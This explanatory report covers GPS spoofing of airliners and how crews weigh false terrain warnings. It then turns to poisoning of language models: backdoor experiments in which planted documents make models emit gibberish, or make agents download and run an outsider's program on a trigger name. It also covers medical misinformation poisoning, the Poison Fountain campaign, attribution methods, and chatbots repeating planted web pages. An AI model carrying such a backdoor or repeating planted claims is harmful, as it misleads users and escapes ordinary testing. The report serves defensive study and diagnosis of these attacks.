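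GPS receivers have a consistency check called RAIM. A receiver normally has more satellites in view than it needs, so it can calculate its position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If the remaining signals fit together much better without one satellite, that satellite is probably faulty. But when all the signals come from one spoofer, they are consistent with one another and pass the check, just as coordinated false readings do on a power grid.

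Pilots can check the satellite position against instruments that do not use satellites, as NORAD's officers did with their separate sensors. An inertial system calculates position from the aircraft's own movements. The calculated position drifts over a long flight, but it does not suddenly jump a hundred miles. Ground beacons give the aircraft's distance or direction from a known point. Some false readings are obvious without a beacon. On one Airbus A320 cruising over Iraq, the display showed a ground speed of zero.

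These comparisons are not always independent. Many inertial systems built since about 2010 are hybrids that use GPS to correct their drift, so a false GPS position can make theirs wrong too. These hybrids also calculate a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not affect.

The flight management computer, which combines the various sources, can make things worse. It stores the locations of ground beacons, and if it accepts a false GPS position, it may reject signals from nearby beacons because they seem too far away. The computer then discards the correct readings, as in the attack that Kim and colleagues designed for power grids, although here nobody planned that effect.

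Operators may not be able to detect a false signal by a sudden change in signal strength, even though it is much stronger than the real one, because receivers commonly measure the ratio of signal to background noise. If jamming makes the noise 100 times stronger and the false signal is also 100 times stronger than the real one, the ratio does not change.

The clock is often more useful. OPSGROUP advises pilots to set a mechanical watch before departure, and some airlines' ground staff detect spoofing by checking the times in an aircraft's automatic messages. A faulty receiver could also give the wrong time, but it is unlikely to break just as the aircraft reaches a known spoofing area.

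Reports from other aircraft are stronger evidence, because a broken receiver affects only one aircraft, while a transmitter affects every receiver within range. The possible causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Which aircraft go wrong | Where | False positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in one receiver | One | Wherever it flies | No reason to match those of other aircraft |
| A design defect | Those with the same equipment | Wherever they fly | May share a pattern |
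| A solar storm | Many types | Over a very wide area | Usually a lost or degraded signal, not one shared false place |
| Spoofing | Many types | Within range of a transmitter | Often the same point or path |

The 2024 data fit spoofing closely. Researchers traced 5,655 flights spoofed in one month to the airspace around Cyprus, where receivers mostly reported that they were at Beirut airport. On 24 August the usual false position changed to Amman. Over the Black Sea, the false position was mostly Simferopol airport in Crimea. Thousands of separate faults would not make receivers on many types of aircraft report the same airport, or switch to another one together.

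In August 2024, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig from which Russian forces had been spoofing ships in the Black Sea. Spoofing in the area then fell significantly, which is further evidence that the false positions came from deliberate transmissions rather than defective receivers.

When several aircraft have navigation faults in the same area, that is good evidence that the cause is outside the aircraft, but it does not show that anyone acted deliberately. IATA lists a malfunctioning television transmitter as a possible source of jamming. An accident is unlikely if the aircraft all report the same false position, because noise from a broken transmitter would not imitate a set of satellite signals that together give a position in Beirut.

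The pattern is also harder to see when the effects are delayed. One oceanic control centre found that the share of its traffic with GPS failures rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 3 percent in June. These aircraft could be far from any transmitter when controllers noticed the problem, so a map of where the failures appeared would not show where the interference came from. Investigators need to compare where the aircraft had been earlier.

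If a receiver recovers after the aircraft leaves an area, that is another sign of an external cause, but failure to recover does not show that the receiver is broken. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. Some receivers needed a full restart to clear their stored data, and a few had to go back to the manufacturer.

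A receiver can also fail by coincidence in a spoofing area. A crew that has encountered spoofing many times may blame it for a real fault and leave the defective part in place. IATA therefore wants maintenance staff to rule out equipment failure before an airline reports confirmed interference. If an error persists after a full restart and on routes far from any spoofing, the receiver probably needs a bench test.

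### Why false warnings destroy trust in a working system

The most serious harm may come after the crew has correctly identified the false data. OPSGROUP found that pilots had become used to distrusting terrain warnings, which delayed their response. Ron Hay, president of the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told Hunt that the true danger was the warnings "becoming normalized".

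The pilots' distrust is reasonable given their experience. Suppose an airline's crews used to hear 20 pull-up warnings a year, half of them genuine, and spoofing adds 480 false ones. The system detects dangerous terrain as well as before, but the chance that any one warning is genuine has fallen from one in two to one in fifty, and telling pilots to trust the equipment will not raise it.

But a one-in-fifty chance of hitting a mountain is still far too high. The safe response depends on where the aircraft is. At cruise altitude, the pressure altimeter, which does not use GPS, shows that no mountain can be in the way. On an approach through cloud, the crew cannot be sure of this.

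Spoofing also makes crews more likely to need a genuine warning on the same flights where it makes the alarm harder to believe. The false data that sets off the alarm can shift the map or turn the aircraft off its route, and several crews reported almost landing on the wrong parallel runway.

Spoofing can make crews distrust instruments it has not affected. OPSGROUP worries that crews will take basic GPWS warnings less seriously, even though these rely on the radio altimeter, not GPS. Some pilots also reported missing other valid warnings among the many false ones that spoofing caused.

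Obeying every warning is dangerous too. One air traffic control centre received 2,021 reports of jamming and spoofing in the first seven months of 2024, including 36 terrain warnings and eight unexpected climbs. An aircraft that suddenly climbs may collide with another above it, and EASA notes that onboard systems prioritise pull-up warnings over collision alerts. In the thin air at cruise altitude, pulling up sharply can also slow the aircraft until it stalls. Some crews saw their speed drop rapidly towards dangerously low levels.

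No source describes a confirmed accident in which a crew ignored a genuine terrain warning because of earlier spoofing. OPSGROUP lists this as a risk but gives no example. The nearest case is the Azerbaijan Airlines crash in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024, which killed 38 people. According to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), the pilots lost GPS and received pull-up warnings while trying to land in fog. Interference stopped them from landing at the planned airport but was not the primary cause of the crash. Nothing indicates that they disbelieved a true warning.

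The absence of such an accident is only mildly reassuring. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents of all kinds among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Flights into terrain are a small part of that total, so their risk could double without being obvious in the statistics for years. Some crews also told OPSGROUP that they had stopped reporting spoofing because they saw it all the time, which makes early signs of trouble easier to miss.

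Safety officials told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that spoofing had disrupted some flights without posing major safety risks. In July 2026 EASA still did not consider it an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory directive. But about 70 percent of the 1,997 people who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern as very high or extreme. The survey probably attracted people who were already worried, but they were also the most likely to have heard the alarms.

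### Whether to switch the warning off

Pilots can inhibit the enhanced system with a terrain override switch, which leaves basic GPWS working. OPSGROUP suggests doing this at cruise altitude in a spoofing area if the airline's procedures allow it. There is no terrain to hit at that altitude, so the crew loses little by doing so. The terrain system receives GPS data separately from the flight management computer, so disconnecting GPS from the computer does not protect the terrain system, although many pilots believed it did.

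A crew that switches the system off may forget to switch it back on before descending. OPSGROUP advises pilots to set a reminder tied to a place on the route rather than a time, because spoofing may have made the clock wrong. Even if the crew remembers, the system may still contain false data, and the crew would then face the same decision near the ground.

A manager at a European airline described a stricter rule in TRT World's *False GPS signal surge near conflict zones complicates flight operation*. The crew flies the emergency manoeuvre on the first warning, even if they think it is false, and then analyses what happened. If the warning returns and the analysis has found no danger, they turn the alarm off. Turning it off prevents the aircraft from repeating the same approach and climb until it runs short of fuel.

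This rule is safe only if the analysis is sound. A genuine warning would also return if the crew repeated the same mistaken approach, so repetition is not evidence that the alarm is false. Before switching it off, the crew needs to confirm the aircraft's position and height from ground beacons, air traffic control or a clear view of the ground.

OPSGROUP would also give pilots a short time, perhaps five seconds, to judge a warning before they respond. At 250 knots an aircraft travels about 640 metres in five seconds, and it might need that distance to avoid the terrain. OPSGROUP makes an exception for basic GPWS warnings, which it says crews should obey immediately. That is sound advice, but it requires startled pilots to recognise which part of the system produced the warning.

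Regulators mostly leave the choice to manufacturers. EASA tells airlines to check position and time against other sources and to follow the manufacturer's instructions for each aircraft. The FAA gave similar advice in January 2024, according to AVweb's *FAA Advises Using Analog NAVAIDS In Spoofing Areas*. Airbus and Boeing issue their detailed guidance through customer portals, so outsiders cannot easily compare it. OPSGROUP complained that manufacturers' guidance on terrain warnings was sometimes strict but did not cover every case. It also said that some airlines increased the danger of a stall by applying the guidance strictly.

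Restarting the terrain computer in flight might remove the need to inhibit it. Operators who do this by pulling a circuit breaker have reported no more false warnings on that flight, although OPSGROUP calls the evidence anecdotal. Manufacturers and regulators have traditionally opposed the practice because a pilot might leave the controls, pull the wrong breaker or damage the panel. Many crews do it without approval, and OPSGROUP argues that an approved procedure would be safer.

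Longer-term remedies include software that clears false data from the terrain system and antennas that reject signals from the wrong direction. OPSGROUP estimated that such an antenna would cost $10,000 to $100,000. In the meantime, IATA wants air traffic control centres to maintain a separate ground-based warning that compares an aircraft's reported pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude for the area. Pressure altitude does not come from satellites, so a controller could still warn a crew that had switched off its own alarm.

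## Planted documents in the training data of language models

Planted text changes a language model that learns from it, so the model does not recover by itself the way an airliner's satellite receiver usually does after leaving an area where someone is sending false signals. In two experiments published in 2025, a tiny share of planted text was enough to cause errors. In one, models wrote gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, and in the other they produced more medical falsehoods. The models otherwise seemed sound, so an operator could easily have mistaken the errors for ordinary defects.

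### How planted text becomes part of a model

A language model learns from text that software has split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable, and repeats this for billions of tokens. In this first stage, called *pretraining*, most of the text comes from the public web and is collected by crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically. In the next stage, *post-training*, developers use smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples to turn the model into a useful assistant.

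Pretraining teaches a model to predict its training text, whether or not the text is true. The parameters do not record which document changed them. Data poisoning therefore leaves a fault in the parameters that reinstalling the model will not remove.

Models also give false answers that nobody planted. They repeat honest mistakes from the web, and they make up plausible statements, which developers call hallucinations.

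### The experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers had generally assumed. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, since even 0.1 percent of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

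The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents, 72 in all.

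The planted documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. Here the trigger was a short phrase and the behaviour was gibberish. To measure it, the researchers gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the *perplexity* of what it wrote next. Perplexity shows how improbable the tokens in a text are:

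perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish consists of improbable tokens, so its perplexity is much higher. A rise of 50 already meant that the text had visibly deteriorated.

Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed in every model with 100 planted documents and worked in all four sizes with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, but the models wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

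A likely explanation is that the trigger phrase did not normally occur in the rest of the training text, so nothing there contradicted the planted documents. Adding more articles about history or cookery would not teach a model that the phrase is harmless. For the smaller models, doubling the clean text barely changed the number of planted documents required, which fits this explanation.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German when it read a trigger phrase. A similar phrase did not cause the switch. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text alone. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the planted text with the rest. In one model it fell faster than in another at first but ended higher.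 Because they had only three such comparisons, the researchers did not propose a rule.

If a backdoor fades over several versions of a model, the model's developer may think that routine updates are fixing an ordinary bug. The developer would then have no reason to look at the training data, and the planted documents could stay in it for the next model.

Anthropic cautions that the same pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Gibberish is convenient to measure, but producing it is a fairly simple behaviour to teach. The experiment also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, which every commercial assistant has gone through.

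### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were planted. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an *agent*, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When a file's path contained a certain company's name, a poisoned agent might issue a command to download and run an outsider's program.

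The backdoor survived, and the largest agent issued the command for 92.7 percent of the test requests that contained the trigger, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle one and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Hu and colleagues tried each request 32 times and counted a success if any attempt produced the command, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The chance of success on a single attempt could therefore be much lower. If it were 8 percent for every request, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93 percent.

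The lower figure matters more to a support engineer because, at 8 percent, an engineer who repeated a user's request once would see nothing wrong 92 times in 100 and might well close the case as a passing glitch.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned agents never issued the harmful command in a standard set of command-line tasks, and the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. Hu and colleagues also gave the trigger to clean models, which never produced the command, so it is very unlikely that the trigger was simply confusing all models of that type.

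These figures come from far more planted text than the 250 documents contained. But the largest agent still occasionally issued the command when the planted share was only 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result from later training. It describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from sample answers. With 2 percent of the examples poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time. It stopped working after clean preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach the model which kind people prefer.

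The two results may not conflict. The backdoor in the second study produced harmful replies, which preference training commonly discourages. Hu's preference examples were about safe conversation and probably had little bearing on commands to a computer. The text was also planted at different stages in the two studies. Until someone varies these conditions one at a time, a developer should not assume that clean post-training has removed a backdoor, or that an error remaining afterward must have another cause.

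### Medical falsehoods without a trigger

False statements in training data can affect anyone who asks about their subject, whereas a backdoor affects only requests that contain its trigger. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. They found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site.

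Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes a test in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent. The misinformation filled 2,000 articles, eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but had a much weaker effect. The difference may be due to the large amount of accurate text about vaccines already on the web, which competes with the misinformation.

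A small rise is also hard to notice. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 medical questions. If the 4.8 percent figure is a relative increase, the poisoned model would give about 105. Chance could easily produce a larger difference between two runs of 1,000 questions. To be reasonably sure of the change, a hospital would need to compare the poisoned model with a clean one on tens of thousands of questions.

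The usual tests could not detect the poisoned models. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team worked, says this was unexpected because the researchers had used the most popular open benchmarks for medical models. These benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so few of their questions are likely to touch on any particular planted claim. A model could learn one dangerous falsehood about a vaccine and still answer anatomy questions correctly.

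The researchers had more success with a *knowledge graph*, a database that records facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their software flagged any statement in an answer that these links did not support. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of harmful outputs, a measure called sensitivity. Sensitivity does not account for sound statements flagged by mistake, so a check that flagged everything would score 100 percent.

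Such a check works because the graph's facts, like the readings from the separate sensors that NORAD's officers consulted, do not come from the source under suspicion, which here is the text the attacker has poisoned. But it shares a weakness with Mackenzie's consistency check, since a true statement about a new treatment would look false until someone added the treatment to the graph.

The check also cannot show a hospital whether somebody planted a false claim or the model hallucinated it. Eric Oermann, whose team developed the check, says it could reduce the risk from hallucinations too. That makes it more useful for protecting patients, but it also means that a flagged answer could have either cause.

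### Poison Fountain

These experiments used models that researchers had trained for the purpose. In January 2026 an anonymous group began a campaign against commercial models. The campaign, called Poison Fountain, asks website owners to supply faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism reported that members of the group work for major American AI companies, but the claim comes only from an anonymous source who spoke to the technology news site The Register. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that five people are involved.

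The organisers say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species, and they want to damage it in response. They cite the experiment with 250 documents as evidence that a few people could do so.

The experiment does not support that conclusion. Its poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Poison Fountain aims to make models less useful in general, so its faulty code has to outweigh the sound code they also learn from. The number of documents needed for that may well grow with the size of the training set. The vaccine study is a closer comparison because it used no trigger, but its misinformation concerned a single subject.

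A study at Texas A&M University found that poor text can cause a more general decline. The researchers took four existing models and trained them further on various mixtures of better posts and poor ones, which were either short and popular or full of attention-grabbing language. The models began to skip steps in their reasoning, according to The Good Men Project's *AI Can Get 'Brain Rot' Like Humans Do*, and later training on better data did not easily restore their performance. But the researchers drew on a collection of a million posts, which is very different from adding 250 documents to 260 billion tokens.

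Nobody had written those posts to harm a language model. If a commercial model declined in the same way, its operators could not tell from the decline alone whether the cause was sabotage or careless selection of ordinary web text.

The most common objection to Poison Fountain is that companies will filter out its code. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises this objection to such campaigns in general, because large AI companies filter and review data before training. It suggests that smaller, specialised systems are more exposed. Code is also easier to check than a claim about vaccines, because a company can run it and see whether it gives the right result. Running the code would catch many errors, but not those that appear only in cases the company did not test.

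A filter can prevent a backdoor without catching every planted document. If it removed 60 percent of 250 planted documents, 100 would remain, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few. It would have to remove a much larger share if someone had published thousands. For the general decline that Poison Fountain is meant to cause, each document the filter misses probably does little harm, so a filter that misses some may still be good enough.

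No source reports that Poison Fountain has measurably damaged a model. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of a MakeUseOf article, says that nobody can prove such efforts have had a wide effect, partly because AI companies rarely discuss them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but this does not show that any have succeeded. Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) describes visible results from a Reddit forum with similar aims, but these came from false pages that search tools read while answering, rather than from training data.

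Poison Fountain could affect how companies diagnose errors even if it never damages a model. A company whose next model writes worse code could blame the campaign, as Byerley blamed the Society for Humanity. It could test that explanation on a model whose training data predates January 2026, which cannot have learned from Poison Fountain. If that model makes the same mistakes, the company needs another explanation for them.

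### Testing for a trigger and comparing versions

Diagnosis is easiest when the operator has a record of the bad answer and the exact request that produced it. The operator can then remove one part of the request at a time and see whether the error disappears. If removing a certain phrase stops the error and restoring it brings the error back, the phrase may be a trigger. Souly and colleagues made essentially this comparison, but they knew the phrase in advance.

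The operator has to run each version of the request many times. If the error occurs in 8 percent of runs, it takes 36 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A dozen clean answers would be very weak evidence that removing a phrase had fixed the error.

Without such a record, the search is much harder. The operator would have to guess a phrase that may be unlike anything in normal use, and similar phrases had no effect on Souly's models. Hu's trigger would be easier to find by accident, because it was an ordinary name that worked even in file locations absent from the planted documents.

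Finding a trigger does not prove that anybody planted it. OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers publish its training data, refuses some harmful requests when they are made alone but complies when the user adds a distracting instruction. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied this behaviour in the published model without planting anything. The model had apparently learned an unfortunate association in training, which from the outside would look much like a backdoor.

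Developers can also compare versions of a model saved at different stages of training to find out when the behaviour began. In the gibberish experiment with 250 documents, most of the models showed no effect for roughly the first half of training, and then it appeared quite suddenly. Searching only the text that a model read just before the change would miss much of the evidence, because the models had to see more than 100 planted documents before the effect appeared, and they had read many of those long before.

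After pretraining, Hu's models rarely issued the harmful command, even with the trigger, because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Fine-tuning taught them the format, and the largest model's score then reached 92.0 percent. An engineer comparing the two versions would naturally blame the fine-tuning data, even though those data were clean.

### Retraining without the suspect documents

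The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect documents and see whether the behaviour disappears. Operators also need to retrain it with the documents included, because training involves random choices and two runs can differ. If the behaviour appears in every run with the documents and in none without them, the documents almost certainly caused it.

Retraining a large model to test suspect data takes too much computation to be routine. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls such retraining "computationally prohibitive". A study of OLMo 2 avoided most of the computation by repeating only the preference training, which used 378,341 pairs of answers. The researchers altered the suspect pairs, retrained from the version saved just before that stage, and collected 100 responses to each of 120 test prompts. This method works only if the error entered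 late in training, because a false document from pretraining would already have affected the saved version.

Retraining can also make planted documents seem harmless. Suppose someone has planted 500 documents with the same trigger and an investigator finds half of them. The investigator retrains the model without these 250, but the other 250 are enough to create the backdoor, so the behaviour remains. The investigator may then decide that the removed documents were harmless and put them back. To avoid this mistake, investigators should search for other documents with the same unusual content before they retrain.

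Outsiders can rarely run the test. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the OLMo models are the only recent, competitive open models whose developers also release the post-training data, software and intermediate versions needed. For most commercial models, only employees of the company that made them can investigate, and like Silver, who vouched for his own company's Machines, they would be judging their employer's product.

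### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Investigators can't retrain a model once for every document, so they need some way to choose suspect documents. *Data attribution* methods rank training examples by how much each seems to have contributed to a particular output. Many compare *gradients*, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make a piece of text more probable.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, and the bad answer would become more probable if they moved in the direction (2, 1). Training on document A moves them by (4, 2), on document B by (1, −2) and on document C by (−1, 0). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 10 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. So A made the bad answer more probable, B made no difference and C made it less probable. Real models have billions of parameters, and a document's effect depends on what the model had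 already learned, so ranking documents this way is only approximate.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from a suspect output and look for the training texts behind it. They adjust the model to make the output more probable, then less probable, and measure how these changes affect its predictions of the training texts. The texts whose predictions change most are the most likely sources. Their method did better than earlier ones on models with known training data, but they still describe the general task as a fundamental open problem.

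To measure how often a method traces a model's answer to the right source, researchers need cases where they already know the source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on an invented encyclopedia, so they knew which article each fact came from. Given a question, the model's answer and the articles, their method ranked the right source in its top ten 52.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 37.3 percent for the best existing search method. It therefore left the right source out of the top ten in nearly half of the cases, even though the researchers had designed the collection themselves.

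Tracing an answer to its source is difficult partly because a document can resemble the answer without supporting it. Li and colleagues included articles on the right subject with the crucial fact removed, and a method that mainly matches words would tend to choose these. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests for the same weakness with distracting documents that share words with the question. It also varies how many documents repeat a fact, which matters because a saboteur is likely to spread false data over many documents.

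Searching training data for a backdoor's trigger phrase can turn up harmless documents as well as poisoned ones. For example, a security researcher's article about a trigger contains the phrase but does not teach the model to misbehave. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a test of attribution in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Some training examples contained the trigger but gave correct answers, so a search for the phrase would have flagged all of them. The test measured how well a method found the poisoned examples and how often it wrongly flagged these harmless ones.

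*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measures success by precision, the share of the top suspects that the researchers had planted. An investigator of a real incident has no list of planted examples and so cannot calculate precision. A method's precision in the laboratory is only a rough guide to how far to trust it on the much larger and messier data of a commercial model.

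The study of OLMo 2 compared the cost of three methods. The cheapest finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies the bad behaviour, then ranks the training examples by how closely they match it. Another compares gradients, and the third has a language model judge the examples. The final column applies the same cost per example to a larger collection:

| Method | Cost of ranking 378,341 pairs | Cost for 100 million documents at the same rate |
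|---|---|---|
| Pattern in internal activity | $30 | About $8,000 |
| Gradients | $320 | About $85,000 |
| Language model as judge | $500 | About $132,000 |

Searching pretraining data could actually cost much more, because web documents are often longer than these examples and larger models cost more to run. It would still cost far less than retraining a large model repeatedly. A developer could use the cheapest method to narrow millions of documents to a few thousand, then examine those with more expensive methods.

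A user's complaint can also narrow the search. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes ways to trace malicious code suggested by a programming assistant back to poisoned training files. One earlier method it considers gives a language model the complaint and one training file at a time. Another removes each file that it confirms as poisoned and searches again until the remaining files appear harmless. Repeating the search matters when many files cause the same behaviour, because the others are still dangerous after the first is found.

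An investigator who correctly traces a model's error to a training document still has to work out why somebody wrote it. If 250 pages all follow the same meaningless phrase with gibberish, it is hard to think of an innocent reason. Two thousand false articles about vaccines are more ambiguous, since many people sincerely believe and publish such claims. A provenance record might show that all the articles appeared in one week on sites with the same owner. If the developer kept only the text and the pages are no longer online, the investigator cannot tell whether the articles came from one saboteur or hundreds of sincere writers.

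## Chatbots that repeat planted web pages

A false web page can change a chatbot's answers within a day, before any model has been trained on it. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and posted it on his own website. He made up the ranking, put himself first, and based it on a contest he had also made up, the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating his claims.

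Google's Gemini app and ChatGPT gave the ranking as fact, as did AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. Claude did not, according to the extract from Germain's BBC article in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Claude may only have been slower to pick up the page. Some answers noted that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

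Landymore's explanation in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* is that a chatbot repeats planted pages when it searches the web for something its training data lack. The timing makes this more likely than the data poisoning suggested by Schneier's title, because developers do not retrain their models overnight.

### How a false page becomes an answer

When a chatbot searches the web, software separate from the language model turns the user's question into a search query, gets a list of pages from a search engine, and copies passages from some of them into the model's input beside the question. In this method, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, the copied passages make the names and claims in them more probable in the model's answer. In the simplest case, a false answer that came from a planted page stops when the page no longer turns up in the search.

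Germain chose a subject nobody else had written about, so the model's input would have contained little relevant text besides the question and his page. A chatbot that finds only one page on a subject cannot check it against another, just as a power grid's control centre cannot check a reading from the only meter on a line. Researchers use the term *data void* for a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

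Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with a page of her own, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributed this mainly to his BBC article and several blog posts, which had repeated the claim, though the BBC article did so to explain that it was false. If he is right, exposing the hoax made it harder for a rival page to displace it.

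Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. The answers did improve. Gizmodo found that AI Overviews no longer named any tech journalist, while ChatGPT gave a hypothetical list and, after further questions, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) reports that Gemini mentioned the page but described it as satire written to test AI search.

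These changes may have come from updates to the companies' systems, as Gizmodo inferred, but articles about the hoax were online by then, and a chatbot that retrieved them would have changed its answer without any update. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police who hula-hoop, which is a better test because it had received less attention. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their interview, AI Overviews still returned praise for two of the imaginary officers. The hot dog answers had probably improved because of the publicity, or because somebody had corrected that one case.

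Companies use the same method to sell products. Germain cited a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, about 44 percent of the time, relied on a blog post whose publisher had ranked itself first. Gizmodo mentions a brand of cannabis gummies that got chatbots to say falsely that its products have no side effects.

According to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam rules also apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine. Its policy now lists attempts to manipulate these answers as spam, and a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

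### The Pravda network and the first audit

Germain admitted his hoax, so the source of the ranking is known. Researchers disagree about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin social media accounts in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but some of its sites get only about 1,000 visitors a month. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, members of the American Sunlight Project argue that the network's real audience may be large language models (LLMs). They call the tactic "LLM grooming".

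*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data to AI developers. The auditors tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as a story that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. They put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, which gave 450 answers.

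The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5 percent of the answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and were inconclusive in 18.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. UNITED24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots* reports that 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda stories containing false claims.

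Sadeghi and Blachez conclude that the network has infected Western chatbots. The audit shows that chatbots repeated claims the network had published, but the network copies its material from elsewhere. A chatbot could have found the same claim on a state news site or in a social media post, or learned it in training.

They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, as evidence of intent. Dougan told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that someone close to the Russian effort had the idea of influencing AI, but the people who run the Pravda sites may not share it and may have more ordinary motives. Other researchers have noted that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and millions of unread articles would serve that purpose too.

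### Why a second study found far fewer false answers

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Their study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less to worry about:

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
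|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each in three versions | 13 questions, each in one version |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.5% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

The two teams found Pravda links at fairly similar rates. Their results differed mostly in how often the chatbots endorsed the false claim, and the wording of the questions can explain much of that difference.

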